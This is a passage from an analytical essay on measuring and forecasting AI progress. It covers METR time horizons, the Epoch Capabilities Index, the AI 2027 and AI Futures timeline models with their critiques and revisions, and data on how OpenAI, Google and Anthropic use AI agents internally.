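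The models succeeded 60% of the time, and task length made little difference. Starting from 60%, making a task ten times longer lowers the predicted success rate by only 6.6 percentage points. In log-odds, the drop is 0.27 per tenfold increase in length, compared with 1.08 in Mertens and colleagues' analysis of METR's original data. The 0.27 drop equals about 0.08 per doubling, far below Kwa and Cheng's cut-off of 0.25. Horizons from such a flat curve are hard to interpret. For all 41 models together, the 50% horizon would be about 100 hours and the 80% horizon less than three seconds.

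A flat curve also makes the doubling time look very short. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to 70%, an increase of 0.44 in log-odds. With a slope of 0.27, tasks can become about 43 times longer before the success rate falls back to 60%. That is 5.4 doublings in 15 months, or one every 2.8 months. The researchers' full calculation gives 2.7 months. With METR's slope of 1.08, the same ten-point gain would be only 1.4 doublings, or one every 11 months.

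Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates. The failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years, depending on task length. If that pace continues, by 2030 the best models will complete 88% to 97% of these tasks to at least the minimum quality a manager would accept. The researchers regard this as a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow.

The shape of the curve affects how suddenly automation arrives. With a steepness of 0.6 per doubling and horizons that double every 3.6 months, success on tasks of a given length goes from 10% to 90% in a little over two years. At the pace in the O\*NET study, the same change would take more than 12 years. In the study's title, "crashing waves" refers to the sudden change and "rising tides" to the gradual one. Most office tasks in the study have no single date on which models become able to do them.

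It is unclear why the two curves differ so much. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks barely changes the slope of its curve. Errors in the workers' time estimates would have to be implausibly large, typically a factor of 5.5, to explain the gap. Mertens and colleagues suspect that the curves differ because METR's tasks have more clearly defined solutions. Subject matter alone can't explain the gap, since computing and mathematical occupations in their own data have a slope of only 0.29.

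The format of the test may matter more. Each model received all the information in one prompt and replied in at most 700 words, without opening files, running programs or asking questions. Long projects often go wrong in those steps, and a worker who reads a short answer may miss errors that would appear when someone tried to use it. The flat curve is good evidence about written answers to self-contained requests, but weaker evidence about whether models can finish a long project.

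### A score without a unit

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does without human time. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects a model's capability to its expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply scores rise as capability increases. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. A program estimates all three together from a large table of benchmark scores. Two models' values of C can be comparable even if the models have no benchmarks in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

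WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar ability, while WeirdML is informative over a wider range of ability.

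The ECI doesn't require timing people on tasks, so it can combine dozens of benchmarks on many subjects, and a peculiarity of one test has less influence than it does in METR's suite. But the index is harder to interpret, as Nguyen and Fithian point out. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and its *FAQ* describes the absolute values as meaningless on their own. Nobody can say what score an AI would need to automate a company's programming, so forecasters can't get a date from the index without first linking it to another measure.

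According to the FAQ, five points on the index corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon when Epoch AI launched the index. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by six points a year. At five points per doubling, the two rates correspond to doubling times of about 4.3 and ten months. The shorter one matches METR's trend since 2023, but this is only partly independent support, because the conversion came from comparing the two measures.

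Single-subject versions of the index can't show whether mathematics or programming is improving faster because, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, the method scales every version to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Comparing them can still show that one company's models are unusually good at mathematics.

### Which measures sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether the recent speed-up appears in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola. It fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked its predictions against the next six months of data, then added one more result and repeated the process.

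Progress on the first three measures sped up. Overall, two straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Scores jumped once when reasoning models arrived, and those models then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the test supports a speed-up but doesn't establish its size. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that growth in the ECI rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year in April 2024, while growth in METR's horizon sped up by only 40%, starting in October 2024.

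Progress on the WeirdML index did not speed up, and a single straight line fitted it best. It is a weak counterexample because it includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models. WeirdML also allows a model just five submissions and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on that kind of problem.

The three measures on which progress sped up draw mainly on programming and mathematics. AI companies have deliberately worked on both, and both suit reinforcement learning because the answers are easy to check. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check. If horizons in such a field are 50 times shorter than METR's and still double every seven months, they would reach one month in early 2031, more than two years later than at the faster pace.

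### Whether the scale creates the exponential

Gregory Lewis raises a more basic problem in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an August 2026 essay. Saying that AI capability is growing exponentially, or that one model was a bigger advance than another, requires a scale with equal intervals, where each extra unit means the same amount of improvement. Temperature in degrees Celsius has equal intervals, unlike exam marks. A pupil who gets six marks out of ten is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but nobody would conclude that the first is 50% better.

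Lewis argues that every measure of AI capability resembles exam marks. The intervals in the ECI come from its logistic formula, which treats a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark as one unit of capability and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Other formulas fit the scores about equally well. An early version of the index put the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 at possibly twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many people had found the earlier advance more impressive.

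METR's horizon has a real zero and a familiar unit, but Lewis thinks its intervals are no more trustworthy as measures of capability. The table's two right-hand columns show the same horizons on different scales, both running from 0 for GPT-2 to 100 for Claude Opus 4.6. The first scale rises in proportion to minutes and the second in proportion to doublings. The figures for the two Opus models are the ones Lewis uses.

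| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Position by minutes | Position by doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 0.5 | 47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 8 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 293 minutes | 41 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 719 minutes | 100 | 100 |

The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is larger than all earlier AI progress combined when the time horizon is measured in minutes, but about a tenth of the progress since GPT-2 when it is measured in doublings. Lewis finds the comparison in minutes absurd and concludes that capability can't be proportional to the time horizon. Overall scores on METR's tasks follow doublings much more closely than minutes, rising about six percentage points per doubling.

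Lewis suggests that the exponential arises because the time a person needs may grow by a constant factor with each step in difficulty. A child who knows the multiplication tables can answer a multiplication question at once, but might need years of study to solve a problem from a doctoral exam. Research on test-takers supports this, since their completion times tend to vary by ratios rather than fixed amounts, and more able people are faster by a roughly constant factor. If Lewis is right, steady improvement in a model would appear as exponential growth once METR converted it into human time.

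The ECI and METR's horizon both show a speed-up in 2024, but the two results may also be less independent than they look. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about one and a half times as sharply as older ones, and many of them test the kind of reasoning that the new models were built for. METR's suite has a similar transition, from the one-step SWAA tasks to the longer HCAST tasks. Lewis suspects that both measures sped up partly because models moved onto more sensitive tests, but calls the evidence far from conclusive. The transition in METR's suite can't easily explain the later speed-up in its horizon. Leading models since GPT-4 have had horizons well beyond the SWAA tasks, yet the doubling time fell from about 5.6 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the 3.2 months calculated earlier for the period up to Opus 4.6.

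Human time is still a meaningful unit even if equal increases in it don't represent equal gains in capability. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so it is useful to know that a model can do a 40-hour task, whether or not it is "twice as capable" as a model that can do a 20-hour one. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord says human time provides a common unit for very different tasks, and he takes the clear trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real. Other measures also show progress, at roughly the same pace for tasks that a program can check. Recent doubling times are about four to six months on METR's suite, WeirdML and Lyptus's hacking tasks.

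Lewis's argument also weakens claims about the size of an advance more than it weakens forecast dates. If a line reaches 167 hours in spring 2027, redrawing it in doublings doesn't change that date. The forecaster only needs a scale on which past progress has been regular. A straight line in hours from Opus 4.6 to GPT-6 Astra would rise by four hours a month and reach 167 hours in spring 2029, while a straight line in doublings would reach it in spring 2027. METR compared curves and found that the earlier record fits the second line better. Lewis accepts this kind of extrapolation as an exercise, but the choice of threshold remains a matter of judgment.

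## Forecasting models built on the time horizon

A forecaster who extends METR's trend line has to choose a doubling time and a threshold. The AI Futures Project has built models in which both are adjustable. The models also allow for the possibility that doublings get easier as horizons lengthen and that AI speeds up AI research, which the plain exponential formula leaves out. Since April 2025, the team's forecast dates have moved by years in both directions. The team publishes most of its inputs, so readers can see which ones caused the changes.

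### AI 2027's timelines model

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI could take over AI research and become superintelligent. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the scenario's first step, the arrival of a "superhuman coder", would happen. This is an AI that does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it per human research engineer on 5% of its computing power.

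Their simpler method starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. They set the doubling time at 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's estimates of seven months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months for models since 2024.

Nikola Jurkovic set the threshold at a month and a half of human work, and Eli Lifland set it at ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought six months would be enough if METR's tasks resembled real work and highly motivated top experts had set the human times. His ten-year figure allows for the ways METR's suite falls short of those conditions.

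They also assigned probabilities to different shapes of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to growth that slows down. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. The table uses the median inputs from March 2025 and a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Threshold | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
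|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | end of 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | spring 2031 | spring 2028 |

The disagreement about the threshold shifts the forecast date by more than two years if the doubling time is constant, but by only about eight months if it gets shorter with each doubling.

The full simulation adds about four months for making the coder fast and cheap, and subtracts about one because companies have better models internally than those they have released. It also assumes that AI speeds up research on the way to the threshold, which makes the dates much earlier. With Lifland's median inputs, the original model gave January 2027 if growth is superexponential and September 2028 if it is exponential.

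A second method estimated when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, and then how much longer it would take to do real work at an AI company. Lifland's median was 2027 with the first method, 2028 with the second, and 2030 after allowing for factors outside both models. Jurkovic's was 2028, and three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch arrived at 2033.

### When each doubling takes less time

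Suppose the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes a fraction r of the one before. The doublings then take D, Dr, Dr² and so on, and the time needed for n of them is the sum of a geometric series:

time for n doublings = D × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If r is below 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total never exceeds D / (1 − r). The horizon goes through infinitely many doublings before that moment and becomes infinite when it arrives. With a first doubling of four months, the formula gives these times:

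| r | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exponential) | 40 months | 80 months | never |
| 0.95 | 32 months | 51 months | after 80 months |
| 0.9 | 26 months | 35 months | after 40 months |

The curve with r = 0.9 reaches infinity in the time an exponential takes to multiply the horizon by about a thousand. The two are hard to tell apart at first, because after 20 months the superexponential horizon is only three times as long as the exponential one, and errors in the human times and a change of task suite could hide that gap. After 36 months it is more than 7,000 times as long. This is why Moss could fit several growth curves to METR's data about equally well and still get very different forecasts.

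The main argument for superexponential growth comes from the meaning of the horizon. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) assumes that some future AI will outperform people on tasks of every length, and so have an infinite horizon. A curve with a constant doubling time never reaches infinity. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, therefore thinks that anyone who insists on an exponential needs a different definition of the horizon. On the natural reading, a company whose model has a horizon of X should still hire a person for coding tasks much longer than X.

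Lifland and Jurkovic also argued that, for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks, because someone who can manage a month's work already has most of the skills needed for two months' work. They were unsure whether this holds for AI, which had so far done better through knowledge than through general reasoning.

Neither argument determines r. Kokotajlo accepts that the horizon could grow exponentially for years and then jump when some missing ability arrives. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt found slightly superexponential growth plausible over the next two years and expected a bigger effect later. Kwa, writing for METR, accepts that there is a good case for eventual superexponential growth but notes that there is little data on how strong it will be. In the AI Futures Model, changing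 only the setting that controls superexponential growth can move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, based on a reading of both the write-up and the code. The authors had given only a verbal description of their superexponential curve, so titotal derived the equation:

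H = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ the first doubling time, α the fraction by which the doubling time shrinks with each doubling (here 0.1) and t the time elapsed. The expression in brackets reaches zero when t = T₀/α, and the horizon is then infinite. With a first doubling time of 4.5 months, this happens after 45 months, around the end of 2028. For 2030 the equation gives a horizon of −2542 − 11372i hours, a complex number that has no meaning as a length of time.

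The date when the horizon becomes infinite depends only on α and T₀. A forecaster could start from a horizon of a nanosecond, set the threshold at a trillion years, and still forecast a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. A Reddit user made a similar change in the team's simulation, cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which is about 36 doublings shorter. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

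titotal doesn't think this makes the curve invalid, since it could be a fair approximation over a short period. The objection is that α has more influence than almost any other input, and the authors had set it at exactly 10% with no range of uncertainty and little justification. An α of 0.1 implies that going from one month to two takes a little over 60% as long as going from one day to two. titotal doubts this, because far more examples and tutorials exist for short tasks. An amateur could get through a week-long job by following tutorials, but a year-long project needs someone with years of experience. The faster growth since 2024 is weak evidence for this particular curve, since it could also be a temporary boost or a move to a faster exponential.

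The authors also argued, mistakenly, that companies were releasing models sooner after training than before, and that accounting for this would make the trend more superexponential. titotal replied that it would do the opposite, because shrinking delays make progress look faster on a chart of release dates than it was. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project rejected most of titotal's other criticisms. It thanked titotal for finding a few mistakes but denied that they made the model a bad one. It conceded that the choice of superexponential curve was fairly arbitrary and that a graph it had circulated didn't match a typical run of the model. But it thought leaving out an important effect for lack of data would be worse than estimating it by judgment. It also argued that the case for shorter doublings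 is much stronger at long horizons, since going from 100 years to 1,000 is probably easier than going from one day to ten.

The authors are right that a constant doubling time is also an assumption. But their reply supports only some superexponential growth at some point, a much weaker claim than each doubling taking 10% less time than the last from 2025 onwards. Lifland's revised model, which was already online when the critique appeared, gave α an uncertainty range. Its median for the superhuman coder was 2029 with the horizon method, two years later than in April, and 2030 with the other method.

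In December 2025 the team disclosed another error, in the code that gradually increased AI's contribution to research. If AI makes research go 1.1 times as fast today and 8.5 times as fast once the superhuman coder exists, the team intended to interpolate the gain above one, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a factor of 1.87 at the halfway point. The code instead interpolated the whole factor, which gives 3.06. The error made the model's median about nine months too early.

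### The AI Futures Model

The team replaced this model in December 2025. The new model forecasts the Automated Coder, a somewhat easier milestone than the superhuman coder because its efficiency requirement is weaker. It extends METR's time-horizon trend as a function of effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, rather than directly of calendar time. The forecaster chooses the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need, and the trend converts it into a required amount of effective compute. The model then simulates how soon a leading company reaches that amount, given its hardware, staff and help from AI. After that point, a measure of research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, determines how fast progress continues.

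With Lifland's median inputs, the new model puts the superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the old one. The team attributes about two of those years to a smaller projected effect of AI on research before full automation. The old model did not include the fact that each software improvement makes the next one harder to find. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff accounts for about one year, and the need for computing power to run experiments accounts for another. The remaining year comes from revised estimates of the inputs, mostly those for the horizon trend, so new measurements of AI explain only a small part of the change.

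The forecast date still depends heavily on the shape of the horizon curve. Changing Kokotajlo's version from superexponential to exponential growth delays the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. If the exponential uses the recent doubling time of about four months, the date is 2030. Kokotajlo was unsure whether that doubling time was the start of superexponential growth. He leaned against the idea because other benchmarks, which nobody expects to grow superexponentially, had also sped up, and because companies had been expanding reinforcement learning at a pace they couldn't sustain. He was also unsure whether the right horizon threshold was a month or 100 years.

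The authors adjust the model's output using their own judgment. Lifland's version gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. Lifland moved this to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Lifland had made a similar adjustment to the *AI 2027* model, which the later corrections justified.

### New inputs in April and August 2026

The table shows the two forecasters' medians through 2026. The last row is for the Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, reached when a company would rather keep its AI than a team of the world's best human researchers.

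| Forecast published | Main new input | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| before April 2026 | | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | faster horizon trend | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | uplift and revenue | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | METR's estimate for Anthropic | during 2027 | during 2027 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave four main reasons for changing their timelines. They switched to TH1.1 and added newly tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6. They also shortened their estimates of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to four for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Finally, Kokotajlo cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one after being impressed by Opus 4.6.

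The update doesn't divide the shift among these reasons, but the geometric series gives a rough idea of their effects. The table starts from the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6, about 70 minutes in February 2026, and changes one of Kokotajlo's inputs at a time. It leaves out AI's effect on research and any change in the growth of computing power.

| Doubling time and threshold | r = 1 | r = 0.95 | r = 0.9 |
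|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months, 3 years | autumn 2031 | spring 2030 | June 2029 |
| 4 months, 3 years | March 2030 | March 2029 | July 2028 |
| 4 months, 1 year | September 2029 | December 2028 | May 2028 |

The shorter doubling time brings the date forward by 11 to 19 months, and the lower threshold by another two to six. The doubling time was changed because of new measurements, while the threshold was lowered because opinion changed about what a given horizon means, even though a new model prompted the change. The choice of r matters as much as both changes together, since the dates in the first row alone span more than two years.

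By August the team had decided that the horizon method has "huge weaknesses". In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be, which can change the forecast enormously. The team kept the method but added two others, giving the most weight to one that uses coding uplift.

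An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't speed up programmers, so the simple version of this method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo used a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. The next table changes one of these three numbers at a time, using other values that the authors discuss.

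| Inputs | Doublings left | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Uplift of 32 needed | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |

Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 delays the date by only four months. In the *AI 2027* model, the difference between the two authors' horizon thresholds moved the date by more than two years, assuming a constant doubling time. The uplift method reduces the uncertainty that comes from choosing a threshold, but present uplift is much harder to measure than a horizon. The value of 1.2 is the upper end of the range in a METR study that probably underestimated the effect, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The value of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's own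 employees.

The doubling time has a weak basis too. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one doubled about every two months. But the 1.25 is a median for some of the heaviest users of Claude Code and the 4 is a geometric mean from a later survey, so the two aren't strictly comparable. The team lengthened the two-month estimate to about 3.5 months because the newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

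A reader of the August post questioned the link between uplift and replacement. The reader argued that speeding up programmers does nothing for a company that has none, so evidence that AI can work without people should count for more. The full version of the model addresses this with another assumption. It tracks the share of coding tasks that AI can do and lets the curve continue past 100%, because the authors expect AI to eventually do all of them.

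Six months earlier, a METR researcher had published a model built around uplift. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes it as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model that forecasts near-full automation of AI research and development. The researcher moved away from time horizons, arguing that the setting for superexponential growth could change the Automated Coder's date from 2028 to 2049, and that the time horizon is probably too poorly defined to settle it. A critic replied that uplift might not give much tighter estimates, and that the model gave an implausibly high probability to 99% automation before 2040.

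The AI Futures Project's other new method uses revenue. The project reports that the leading company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It extends that relation to the revenue it would expect at a company that had just built an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for its customers.

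All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made the team somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people estimated the inputs for each method and all three then use the same simulation of AI research. The team mentions that they may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, and that Lifland had looked at results from the simple uplift model before choosing inputs.

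The forecasters still disagreed widely. Kokotajlo's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, Brendan Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. All these dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

### Anthropic's acceleration and the November forecast

METR then estimated how fast one leading company, Anthropic, was actually progressing. Its staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had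 from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval doesn't include uncertainty about the method. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR suggests the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. The result also applies mainly to tasks with clear answers.

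METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

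Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra had no part in METR's assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If algorithms normally provide between half and two thirds of it and compute keeps growing as before, doubling total progress requires algorithms to improve 2.5 to three times as fast. Better algorithms require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so tripling it with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Cotra assumes algorithmic progress becomes two to three times as fast, which gives a labour uplift of four to nine.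 Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra's rough final guess is ten. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

An uplift that large would greatly change the August forecast. If Kokotajlo had entered 10 instead of 2 in November, the simple model would have required only 1.1 more doublings and put the Automated Coder about five months away. Cotra's figure covers all research labour, not just coding, so it isn't an exact substitute, but the forecast still depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured well.

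In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the forecast five days after METR's assessment came out. They inferred from the assessment that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the team's most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. All the authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

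A Superhuman AI Researcher must also be able to automate coding, so Lifland's date for that had moved forward by at least two years in under three months. The post lists separate dates for several inputs:

| Input | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Research taste, improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
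| Growing effect of each capability-index point on software research | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Labour uplift reported by staff | mid-2028 |

The earliest date comes from the input with the least public evidence. When the authors also require a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the model's date moves later, because its runs then imply slower growth in AI's contribution. With METR's estimate of 1.4 for all companies' models and the same 80% share, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.3. Most of the remaining methods rely on information from Anthropic or its employees, so their agreement on 2027 or 2028 is not independent confirmation. The authors warn that they wrote the post quickly and may have made mistakes, but they think any mistakes are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusion.

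The model gave very little probability to what happened next, so it needs repair, and the authors hadn't settled on why it missed. Their revised dates are therefore best read as conditional on METR's estimate being roughly right. None of the four simpler inputs in the table is a time horizon.

### Grading *AI 2027*

In February 2026, the team also compared each measurable prediction in the original scenario with what had happened (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*). They calculated that, overall, real progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario's. Averaging over individual predictions, instead of first grouping them by category, would have given 75%, though they think that method is worse.

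The individual results varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Uplift from AI was behind schedule, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of the scenario.

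Whether the time-horizon forecast looks almost exactly right or much too fast depends on which prediction the measurements are compared with. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the April 2025 model that matches the scenario's speed, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph the team originally shared, which contained an error.

By July 2026 newer data had raised the overall figure to about 75%, and in August the team gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and how it combined them. Kokotajlo also forecasts from this figure. The scenario takes 1.75 years to get from April 2025 to an Automated Coder at the start of 2027. At 75% of that pace, the same progress takes 2.3 years and ends in mid-2027. At 60% it ends in early 2028, and at 90% in March 2027. These dates assume that events follow the scenario's path at a constant relative speed,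 but the November post already reports a departure from that path. If METR's estimate is right, AI's contribution to the pace of research is about five months ahead of the scenario.

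## Benchmark tasks compared with work inside AI companies

Forecasters who use time horizons to predict when AI research will be automated assume that success on METR's tasks carries over to that research. It may not, partly because METR's tasks, like those in most AI benchmarks, are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out. Reinforcement learning suits the same kind of work, so companies tend to train their models on tasks that resemble benchmark tasks.

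A benchmark of AI research tasks can fail to test the hardest part of the work done inside AI companies. METR (2026) considers it plausible that agents can solve "textbook" or "toy" research problems without being able to improve the highly optimised algorithms that leading companies already use.

### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, a report on how its researchers use coding agents. Of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. These shares are low given that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about 40 hours on METR's tasks.

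Success also depends heavily on the type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had explained how it makes such estimates in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). An AI agent classified each task's outcome, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the November figures come from the same method, both the successes and the hours are estimates, and nobody timed a person on the same work. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably makes the agents look more capable than they are, since models do best on work with a clear result.

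Counting only tasks finished without intervention has the opposite effect. In September OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, a 35% success rate without intervention implies a rate of more than 70% when successes with intervention are also counted.

Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. They have little reason to hand over work they expect an agent to get wrong, so the success rate on delegated tasks is probably higher than it would be on all their work. A change in what they delegate can look like progress even when the agents are no better. Suppose agents succeed on 79% of one kind of task and 25% of another. The overall success rate is 52% if researchers delegate equal numbers of each, and about 66% if three quarters of the delegated tasks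 are the easier kind.

The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's task mix changed between March and October, so better models and better choices of tasks could both explain the improvement. The change could also have hidden some progress, because OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level work than before, and sorting tasks by hours only partly corrects for that.

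Google has also released data on its internal use of AI. Its safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and finds that some parts of the work are becoming automated but humans remain involved.

### Naam's comparison

Ramez Naam argues that these data contradict forecasts based on METR's chart. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, the chart implies a horizon 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's data, which come from the Gemini 4 Argon model card. The table gives these ratios and two others from the same article.

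| Source of the 80% horizon | Ratio to OpenAI's | Ratio to Google's |
|---|---|---|
| ECI score of the matching model, converted to METR's scale | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Best ECI score on 1 September 2026, converted to METR's scale | 133 | 177 |

In the last row, the best model's 80% horizon is 26.7 hours. Dividing that by the two ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. If the first row uses the same internal estimates, the matching models would have 80% horizons of a little over six hours on METR's scale.

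The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no unit of time, so the comparison requires converting ECI scores into time horizons. The conversion is based on models that have both an ECI score and a METR horizon.

The first row is the fairest comparison because it pairs each company's data with the corresponding model's benchmark performance. The ratios in the last row are about four times as large because they use the best model available on 1 September. They therefore combine the gap between benchmarks and real work with the gap between different models.

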